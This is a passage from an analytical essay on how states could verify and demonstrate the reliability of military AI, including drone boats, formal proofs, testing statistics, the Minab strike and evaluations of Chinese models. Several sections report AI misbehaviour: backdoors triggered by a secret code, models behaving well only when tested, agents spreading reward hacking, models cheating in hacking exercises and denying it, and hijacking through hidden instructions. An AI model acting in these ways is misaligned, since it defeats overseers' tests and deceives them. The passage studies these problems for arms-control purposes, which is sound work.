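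Tamper-proof records would help a rival learn what happened after an incident. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed such records in their 2013 paper, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, to check that a person had ordered each attack. A state would record what the weapon's operator saw and did, keep the record secret and deposit only its hash with an international body. If another state complained, the owner could release the record of that attack, and the hash would show that nobody had altered it since.

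A drone boat could send such a hash even over a poor radio link, because the hash is only 32 bytes long. If the boat then fired on a Chinese destroyer by mistake, the United States could release five minutes of records and keep the rest of the voyage secret. But the hash can't show that the record was true when the boat made it. A navy could feed a false order into the recorder as the boat fired, so China would need some confidence in the recorder. The five minutes of records might well also reveal the range of the boat's sensors.

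### What a theorem can guarantee

All the methods above prove the result of a test, and a test covers only the cases in it. Formal verification can cover infinitely many cases. It is a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that a program has some property for every input of a given kind.

Suppose a boat uses a tiny neural network to decide whether to fire on another vessel. The network takes the vessel's closing speed *a* and distance *b*, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates *h* = max(0, 2*a* − *b*). The boat fires only if the score *h* − 0.25 is above zero. For any slow vessel at medium range, with *a* between 0.1 and 0.3 and *b* between 0.4 and 0.5, the value of 2*a* − *b* lies between −0.3 and 0.2. So *h* is at most 0.2 and the score is at most −0.05, which means the boat never fires on such a vessel.

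The same method works on larger networks, but the ranges widen with each layer and often become too wide to prove anything useful. The theorem also covers only the sensor's readings, so it no longer applies if the sensor wrongly reports that a trawler is approaching fast. Nobody has a mathematical definition of what a fishing boat looks like on camera, so nobody can prove that a network recognises every one.

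It may be better to prove something about the ordinary code around the network. Suppose a small program, the gate, keeps the gun disabled unless an authorised officer's signed order has arrived within the last ten minutes. A proof that the gate does this would hold whatever the network decides. It would be strong evidence that the gun never fires without an order, but no evidence that it always works when it should, since the proof would also hold for a boat with a broken gun.

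The navy might not want to publish even this theorem, because it would show an enemy that jamming the boat's radio for ten minutes disables the gun. Zero-knowledge methods don't fully solve this, since a theorem can't reassure a rival that isn't allowed to read it. But the navy could publish a weaker theorem, that the boat never fires without an order from the last 24 hours. This follows if the gate requires an order from the last ten minutes. It still rules out the boat firing a week after losing contact, and it gives much less help to an enemy who wants to jam the radio.

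Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. The researchers started from existing tests, which feed a program random inputs to try to crash it, and automatically converted them into precise statements. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While producing the proofs, which total about 180 million lines, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

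The proofs cover compiled code, the instructions a processor actually runs, so a rival doesn't have to trust the compiler that produced them. A navy that has proved its gate free of such bugs can also publish the gate's code with less fear of what an enemy will find in it. If it prefers to keep the code secret, it could run the proof checker inside a sealed chip and release only the theorem and the verdict.

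The results don't extend to the neural network that identifies warships. They also relied on existing tests that described what the software should not do, whereas someone would still have to specify how a drone boat's gate should behave. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. If the navy's engineers forgot that a maintenance laptop can also enable the gun, the boat could fire without an order even if the proof had no errors.

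### Whether AI has anything to measure

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) argues that nuclear inspectors can measure physical things, but nobody has a comparable way to detect, before the damage is done, that an AI system will do something harmful. As an example of nuclear inspection, it describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, and any trained expert could confirm the result against an objective standard. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks can't yet offer evidence that all experts would accept.

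This seems right about behaviour but too pessimistic about identity, because a hash identifies a model more precisely than neutrons identify a missile. But unlike a missile's neutrons, which are closely connected to what makes it dangerous, a hash reveals nothing about whether a boat will fire on a trawler. To learn that, a rival has to rely on test scores, and cryptography can't settle the statistical question of how much those scores reveal about behaviour in war.

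A dishonest state could exploit this gap by training a model that behaves well in every test but changes its behaviour when it receives a secret 64-bit code, which the navy would broadcast at the start of a war. A random test item would have about a one in 18 billion billion chance of containing the right code. The commitment, the score and the check on the boat would all be genuine. The June 2026 paper raises the more worrying possibility that a model might learn to behave well only during tests, without its owner knowing. A verified gate would limit the harm in both cases because it doesn't depend on what the network has learned, but it would not make the network better at recognising trawlers.

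Cryptography can prove a great deal about the model a navy chooses to show, but it can't prove anything about an undeclared model in another port. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage suggests paying large rewards to whistleblowers who report such deceptions, including showing outside auditors a special model. For a military programme, that would mean one state offering money for another's secrets, which most governments would call espionage.

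### What negotiators could prepare

The June 2026 paper calls on AI researchers to build the missing verification tools and on states to settle which parts of a system inspectors could see. It doesn't conclude that verification is impossible. Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reporting that the strongest verification systems for nuclear arms limits, non-proliferation and test bans have no known major failures. Early non-proliferation inspections, however, concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a bomb.

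Baker therefore recommends that states develop ways to inspect AI chips without revealing what is on them, and that they start with a limited system they can expand quickly. He writes about training large models in data centres, where inspectors can count chips. But one of his examples of a possible rule directly concerns reliability. It would require developers to train large models for autonomous weapons in ways that reduce unintended behaviour, for instance by exposing them to deliberate attacks.

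Checking such a rule would require proof of how a state trained its model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports progress on zero-knowledge proofs of training for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Proving a sample of 512 tokens took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, not counting the time needed to commit to the weights. That makes spot checks plausible, but proving a full training run would be much harder because large models train on trillions of tokens.

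Many current proposals concern agreements to slow the development of the most advanced AI. One approach would check that monitored chips only run permitted models and don't train new ones. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on it too heavily, because checking training directly, though probably harder, would allow some training to continue. To judge reliability, a rival mostly needs to know which model a boat runs and how it performs, which is what present methods prove best. But a drone boat's computer is likely to be harder to monitor than a data centre, because it could fit in a suitcase, while a data centre is large, stays in one place and uses a lot of electricity.

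States could practise these verification methods before they need them. Brundage cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tried out methods for detecting underground nuclear explosions, and suggests that militaries may eventually test each other's AI in a similar way. He would start with pilot projects in industry. The United States and China could also practise on an open-weight model that classifies ships, with one side trying to cheat and the other trying to catch it. Neither would risk revealing secrets, and their engineers would learn whether they could agree on which chip, room and test photographs to use.

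## Can reliability be measured well enough to be worth showing?

A sealed chip can certify that a drone boat's software passed 1,000 tests, but the certificate is only as useful as the tests. The four positions first divide over whether testing can show how a system will perform in a crisis or a war. People who want states to demonstrate reliability, publish their procedures or prove their scores all assume it can. If it can't, even a completely honest state has little evidence of reliability to offer.

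### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate *p* and passes all of *n* independent trials. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with that result, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the answer is about 3/*n*. This "rule of three" gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because a system that failed more often than 3/*n* would pass every trial less than 5% of the time.

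| Claim | Clean trials needed | Time at 50 staged encounters a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one failure in 10 | About 30 | Less than a day |
| Fewer than one in 1,000 | About 3,000 | Two months |
| Fewer than one in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 20 months |
| Fewer than one in a million | About 3 million | 164 years |

In the earlier signalling example, 100 trials without a failure raised a rival's confidence to 99% only because the system had to be one of two known kinds. Without that assumption, the rival could conclude only that the system probably fails in fewer than 3% of trials.

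If 100 American boats each meet ten other vessels a day and wrongly open fire in one encounter in 10,000, they will cause an incident about every ten days. At one in a million, they will cause one about every three years. Reassuring China that the boats will never fire by mistake therefore requires roughly the level of evidence in the last row of the table. Showing that they will work when needed is much easier, since a boat that works nine times in ten would worry most attackers.

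A demanding test is risky even for the owner of a good system. A boat that fails on average once in 10,000 encounters has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the rate its owner wants to claim. If the test allows one failure, the owner needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

### Software that would take a million years to test

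Engineers faced this problem long before they put machine learning in weapons. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see a single failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

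Testers usually fix faults as they find them, so they could try to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with results from an older experiment, in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but at ten inputs a second, the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

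They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing is enough. The exception doesn't fit a boat that rarely has to decide whether to fire, because the boat's software processes camera and radar data all the time, and errors can build up. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery made it miss an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers, as CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) recounts. The error grew with every hour the battery ran, so short tests would probably not have exposed it.

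Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. They argued that someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about even odds of running another 1,000 without failing. They thought other evidence, such as a careful development process, could not add enough confidence to meet the most demanding standards. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

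A program may be good enough to run for a billion hours without failing, but testing alone can't establish that before anyone uses it. Airlines eventually get much of the missing evidence from millions of routine flights. But a weapon spends most of its life in peacetime, so its owner collects very little evidence of how it performs in war.

### How war breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the system stays the same, none of which is safe to assume in a war.

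Even in peacetime, testers often produce thousands of simulated encounters by varying a few hundred scenarios. Suppose 30,000 encounters come from 300 scenarios, 100 from each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. The 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 594 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 200.

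Failures can also spread from one system to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The experiments measured cheating, defined as passing an automated check without doing the task properly. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing such agents one at a time would badly underestimate how often a group fails together. This matters most for software agents that share their work at a headquarters, and much less for boats that exchange only positions.

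Conditions in war also differ from those on the test range. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscapes are so different. The system may remain confident even when it is wrong. ARI's *The New Iron Triangle* adds that militaries struggle to find representative data for war, and cites a US Government Accountability Office finding that the Pentagon lacks data usable for AI.

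A small change in the mix of conditions can greatly change the error rate. Suppose a boat misidentifies one vessel in 100,000 normally and one in 50 under jamming. If testers jam it in 0.1% of trials, they will measure about three errors per 100,000 vessels. In a war where the enemy jams it half the time, it will misidentify about one vessel in 100, more than 300 times the rate measured in testing.

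The enemy will also look for cases in which the system fails. If a certain decoy would turn up in only one random test in a million, 30,000 tests have a 97% chance of missing it. An enemy that discovers the decoy can use it in every encounter, as the Go player did with KataGo's weakness. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports a public contest from November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of AI models. Of those attempts, 2.8% succeeded, and the rate for the hardest model to break was 0.3%. By the rule of three, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 95% chance of breaking that model at least once in 1,000 tries. A military would give attackers far fewer tries, but it would also face professional attackers.

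Updates weaken the evidence too, though they don't erase it. Suppose a boat has passed 30,000 trials, and the navy then installs an update that has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that appears in one encounter in 100. That possible fault adds an average of five failures per 10,000 encounters, which is five times the bound established by the old trials. The navy wouldn't have to repeat all 30,000 trials to check for it, because about 300 clean trials of the new version would be good evidence against a fault that common. Ruling out a rare new fault, though, would take as long as it did the first time.

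### The dispute over missile-defence software

In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned shield against Soviet missiles. He argued in a series of short essays that nobody would be able to trust its software. The designers couldn't know what Soviet warheads and decoys would look like, and the enemy would also attack the computers. Large programs normally become dependable because people use them and fix the faults they find. The shield would have to work in its first real battle, which would end too quickly for repairs, and no test short of nuclear war would be realistic.

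The Eastport group, a panel the programme had commissioned, answered later that year that the software was feasible if the designers built the whole system to suit it. It recommended using many units that engineers could test separately and that could fight with little coordination, instead of a single, tightly coordinated defence. Other supporters said the shield didn't have to be perfect. If each of three layers stopped 90% of the warheads that reached it, only one warhead in 1,000 would get through.

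Parnas replied that nobody had a basis for the 90%, and that multiplying the figures assumed the layers would fail independently. If the same decoy fooled all three, 100 warheads in 1,000 could get through. He also thought a single percentage made as little sense for a battle between skilled opponents as it would for a chess player.

The United States never built the full shield, so nobody found out who was right. Parnas doubted that program verification could help, and that part of his case is weaker now that AI can prove properties of large programs. But those proofs need a specification, and it is still hard to write one for an unknown battle. The Eastport reply seems more persuasive for drone boats than it was for the shield, because a navy can rehearse with individual boats against real ships every week, which nobody could do with a defence against thousands of nuclear missiles.

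### What current tests find

Military headquarters already use language models. ARI cites reporting that American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the Maven targeting system during the 2026 war with Iran. Civilian tests of such models are therefore relevant to intelligence and planning tools, but less so to a boat's camera software.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues made the most careful recent attempt to separate reliability from capability. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running every task five times. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose. Their twelve measures covered whether an agent behaved consistently, handled these changes, accurately signalled when it was likely to be wrong and avoided serious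 harm.

If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its runs at a task, its score for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that fails every time scores the maximum of 1, so the measure is separate from skill. Overall, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which the models became much more capable. It rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when someone rephrased a request.

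The newest models tested were better at judging how confident to be, which matters for a military because a system that can signal when it is likely to be wrong can refer the decision to an officer. More capable models have appeared since. Rabanser and colleagues left out deliberate attacks, so even a perfect score would not show that a system is reliable when a rival is trying to make it fail. A perfect safety record in five runs of 26 tasks would also reveal little about rare disasters, since the upper bound on the failure rate after 130 clean trials is about 2.3%.

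Some models also try to cheat on their tests. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on five models it had tested on hacking exercises with fixed rules. Zhidongxi's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The lowest rate among the five was 7.8%. The cheating included searching online for answers and attacking systems outside the exercise. Most of the models would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. For this reason, the institute checks its published results by hand. A rival given a score from an automatic test would want to know whether anyone had checked it by hand too.

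By December the best models appeared to cheat much less, although on different tasks. Gray Swan's tracker averages the share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8% and that testers repeated each variant five times. With so few runs, the estimates are rough. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

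These differences are large enough to show that developers can make agents more trustworthy and that an outsider can measure the improvement. But even a rate of 0.8% means one run in 125. That could be acceptable for an assistant whose work an officer checks, but it would be intolerable for a weapon that acts alone.

Published trials of military AI support even weaker claims. If all 27 of the autonomous F-16 intercepts announced in August succeeded and were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as 10.5% at 95% confidence. If the 13 interventions in the US Navy's exercise with four prototype vessels occurred at random, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about one every 2,260 nautical miles. Counting only the six that may have involved real concerns lowers the bound to about one every 3,940. Both figures would help a navy plan its next trial, but they fall far short of showing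 that the vessels would never start a fight.

### When a system behaves differently under test

*Off Target*, the CNAS working paper of March 2026, raises a problem that more trials may not solve. It distinguishes an unreliable system, which pursues the right objective but makes mistakes, from a misaligned one, which has learned the wrong objective. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. If every hostile ship in a navy's training data approached at high speed, a boat's software could similarly learn to fire on fast ships. It would pass any number of tests in which the fast ships were hostile, and making it more capable might only make it better at hitting fast ships that were not hostile.

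Advanced language models may also notice that they are being tested. On some tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, up from less than 10% for the previous version. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often. If a system acts differently when it suspects a test, its trials are not a sample of its behaviour in war, and the rule of three doesn't apply however many trials are run.

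CNAS thinks military use could make misalignment more likely to surface, because war is full of unfamiliar situations and enemies will try to create more. Developers have also mostly trained models to be honest and harmless, but a military model may need to deceive an enemy, and only when an officer authorises it. The Pentagon accepted in its January 2026 strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A rival could reasonably take that as evidence about how long the US will test its systems.

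The evidence is much stronger for language models than for narrow military software. A program that only sorts ships by type has no apparent way to detect a test, although it can still learn the wrong rule. CNAS acknowledges that the most alarming experiments used contrived situations and that misbehaviour in real use has so far been milder. Sonnet 4.5 is also an old model now.

CNAS recommends that the government build test environments that closely resemble real military systems, and run exercises in which a red team plays a misaligned model and tries to get past the safeguards. These exercises test whether the safeguards would hold even if the model were misaligned. CNAS also wants developers to be able to prove how they trained a model without revealing their methods, which it says could help the United States give other countries credible assurances.

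### Claims modest enough to test

The statistical objections concern extreme claims, but a state can often make a smaller one. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at Britain's defence research laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though doing so won't always be practical. A navy might claim only that its boat misidentifies fewer than one large ship in 1,000, in daylight, within a particular area and without jamming. Three thousand trials without an error would support that claim, and the boat could hand control to a person or hold its fire outside those conditions. The claim would be less useful if the boat couldn't detect when the conditions no longer held.

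Simulation can supply more trials than any test range, and testers can add fog, decoys and damaged sensors that they would rarely meet at sea. They must also check the simulator against reality. If the simulator predicts four failures in 200 staged encounters and the navy sees ten, the simulator is probably wrong, since ten or more failures would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But 200 encounters can't confirm a prediction of one failure in a million. Simulation is therefore useful for finding faults and comparing versions, but much weaker as proof that the rarest failures won't happen.

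A separate safety gate that limits what the boat can do may help more. Suppose the AI wrongly decides to fire in one encounter in 1,000, and the gate lets through one wrongful shot in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the boat would fire wrongly once in a million encounters, and about 3,000 clean trials of each would support that claim. Butler and Finelli warn against multiplying failure rates this way, because programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. If a tenth of the AI's wrong decisions came in conditions that also disabled the gate, the boat would fire wrongly about once in 10,000 encounters. A gate that relies on an officer's signed order is less likely to fail at the same time as the AI than one that relies on the AI's own camera.

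It is more realistic to compare the AI with human crews than to expect perfection. Nobody has shown that a tired crew misidentifies fewer than one ship in a million, and in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. If crews make mistakes in 5% of staged encounters and the AI in 2.5%, about 900 encounters for each would usually be enough to detect the difference. A rival might still prefer the crews, because their mistakes are less likely to happen on every ship at once, but it would have reason to think that the AI makes mistakes no more often than they do.

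### What evidence would settle the matter

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another. The same is true of evidence. A convincing test for a program that sorts satellite images would be nearly useless for a swarm of drones.

| System | Claim worth testing | Evidence that would largely settle it |
|---|---|---|
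| Image classifier for intelligence | Its error rate in a named region | Thousands of recent images, drawn at random and unseen by the developers, with a separate test against decoys |
| Munition that finds its own way after losing contact | It usually hits the chosen target | Dozens of live firings under jamming, with other possible targets nearby |
| Boat that may fire without further orders | It rarely fires by mistake | A verified gate, thousands of staged encounters and a long record at sea |
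| Swarm | One fault doesn't spread through the group | Trials of whole swarms, with each run counted as a single trial |
| Chatbot for intelligence or planning | Staff catch its serious errors before anyone acts | Unannounced exercises that compare staff with and without the tool |

For planning tools, the exercise has to measure the staff as well as the software. A headquarters could plant false reports like the one about the cargo ship and count how many its officers catch before aircraft take off. It could not show whether the tool gives good strategic advice this way.

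Nuclear warning is the hardest case. A government could run an AI warning system beside its existing one for ten years, without connecting it to anything, and count the false alarms. By the rule of three, a count of zero would show only that false alarms probably occur less than about once every three years. The trial would provide almost no evidence that the system could recognise a real attack, because none would have occurred. A government that wanted to reassure a rival would do better to show that several people and a separate set of sensors stand between the AI's warning and any decision to launch.

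## What a rival can learn without being shown

Chinese crews can watch the US Navy's drone boats at sea instead of relying on the Navy's account of how they behave, and Chinese analysts can study how American systems perform in a war. Americans can download and test some of the AI models that Chinese forces use. Each side can also read what the other's officials write, how much they spend and what they argue about. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis called evidence of this kind "indices", which observers trust because it seems too closely tied to the truth for the other side to manipulate. The more a rival can check on its own, the less a system's owner has to prove, which is also why negotiators prefer limits that each side can monitor for itself.

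### Watching the vessel

Chinese officers off Luzon can see how an American boat moves without reading its code, and proposals for rules of the road depend on this. They may also be able to work out whether a person or a program is steering. If they jam the boat's radio and it keeps avoiding traffic, a program is probably in control. If it stops, it may need a person, or it may be programmed to stop when it loses contact. Jamming a foreign navy's boat is a hostile act, but the officers could learn the same thing when a storm or a failed satellite link cuts the boat's connection.

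In 2021 CNAS raised the idea of keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarised zone or a civilian flight path. A ban on all uncrewed vessels would be easier to monitor than a ban on autonomous ones, because an observer can often see that a vessel has nobody aboard but can't see whether it is operating autonomously. CNAS expects agreement to be hard to reach in the places most at risk, because a state that keeps its forces out of disputed waters may seem to weaken its claim to them.

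Watching is also slow, and it reveals only how the boats behave in peacetime. If Chinese ships met American boats twice a week for a year and saw no violation, they could conclude only, by the rule of three, that the boats break the rules in fewer than about 3% of encounters.

### Counting hits in Ukraine

Combat can provide some evidence that is unavailable in peacetime. In Ukraine, some drones carry software that keeps them on a target after jamming has cut the pilot's link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures are rough and don't come from a controlled trial, and pilots may save the better drones for easier targets.

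Russian soldiers can estimate the drones' reliability themselves by counting how many hit, and their engineers can take apart the ones that crash. They will find it harder to tell whether a miss came from the software, the pilot or a weak battery. Reliable counts of drones that attacked the wrong target are also much harder to find than claims about hits.

### The school in Minab

The best-documented targeting error of the 2026 war with Iran happened on its first day, 28 February, when an American Tomahawk strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

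The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. The building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, and officers at US Central Command had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. An American official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to the US military. American responsibility and the use of outdated data are fairly well established. However, The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the US military had still not officially accepted responsibility in September.

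AI's part in the error is much less certain. Claude, running inside the Maven targeting system, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day (The Decoder, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that Maven had recommended the school site. Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who listed overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts.

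Other reports emphasise human failures. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but investigators found that the targeting staff missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems didn't exchange information, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were in the Pentagon's software for preparing targets.

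Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to Particle News' *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school*. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he too believed a person had made the final decision. These accounts could all be true, since a person can approve a target that a machine suggested based on a faulty record. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so the claim that AI was partly to blame remains an allegation.

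Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. If a thorough check of one target took two hours, checking 1,000 targets in a day would need 250 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

### What an enemy can't see from the craters

Iran knows which buildings the missiles hit, but not which targets American officers rejected. Suppose an AI system suggests 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and human reviewers catch 45 of the errors. The enemy sees five mistaken strikes. It would also see five if the AI made only five errors and the reviewers caught none.

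These two militaries would perform very differently in a faster war. If the first military's reviewers had time to catch only half the errors, that military would hit 25 wrong targets, while the second would still hit five. Battlefield results are therefore good evidence about the whole targeting process under that war's conditions, but rather poor evidence about the AI.

Militaries also change their systems after a disaster. The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Iran saw the failure in February but can't easily tell whether the changes work.

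Chinese military writers have taken a mostly favourable view of American AI in the Iran war. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that in April PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, said the campaign had "validated" the technology's potential. Kuang Lasheng, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Science, credited the years of spying and rehearsal that had supplied the AI with data, and warned that even powerful algorithms are of little use with outdated information.

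That is a reasonable lesson to draw from Minab, and it could also help an enemy decide what to corrupt. But Breaking Defense's *What China’s PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) finds that the war largely reinforced what Chinese researchers already believed. They may have paid less attention to evidence that didn't fit those beliefs.

### Testing the rival's models

An open-weight model gives a rival much better access than a battlefield does. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers. CAISI needs no permission, and the developer can't give it a specially prepared version.

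NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises CAISI's first large comparison, which covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. That month CAISI also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

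| Chinese model | A main result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 8% for American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Scored 50.5% on a hacking benchmark, CVE-Bench | 65.6% for GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Scored 44% on a non-public software benchmark | 78% for GPT-5.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Resisted all the public hijacking attacks | More robust to tailored attacks than other open-weight models tested, less than closed American ones |
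| Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of 32, on average, in a simulated network attack | 28.5 for the best American models |

A hijacking attack hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent work for the attacker. In the 2025 comparison, agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading American models. This comes closer to testing military reliability than most benchmarks do, because an enemy would try the same attack. GLM-5.2, from a different company, did better less than a year later, which is a reason not to judge Chinese AI by old tests.

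To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method for comparing students who have answered different exam questions. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability into a score, with each additional 400 points multiplying the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

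The V4 Pro test also shows that an outside check can correct a developer's claim. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had chosen its benchmarks before seeing any results, found its capability closer to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old.

China could reasonably point out that CAISI works for its rival. In NIST's announcement of the 2025 results, the US commerce secretary declared that "American AI dominates". But anyone can download the weights and repeat the public tests. China can't check the leading American models as thoroughly, because their developers keep the weights secret.

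### From the open model to the fielded system

Chinese forces seem to want these models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of military procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools over six months in 2025. That is few for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day, but Reuters also found a dozen tenders involving DeepSeek and only one that mentioned its competitor Qwen. The state-owned company Norinco has unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products in the documents existed.

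Testing DeepSeek is still not the same as testing that vehicle. The Chinese military and its suppliers have very likely adapted existing language models into specialised ones for intelligence work, according to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*. Retraining a model on secret data might remove a weakness that CAISI found or create a new one. An officer may also check the model's output before anyone acts on it.

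Much smaller changes can affect results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a short set of instructions from Z.ai. It also warned that tests through the developers' online services might give different results from tests on CAISI's servers.

A rival may find a weakness in the open model more useful than the model's score. American engineers could practise hijacking DeepSeek as often as they liked and then try the best attacks on a Chinese military system. Some might work there too, just as the attack on KataGo also worked on other Go programs. The Americans would learn where to probe the military system, but not how often it fails.

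### Budgets, strategies and a quarrel with a supplier

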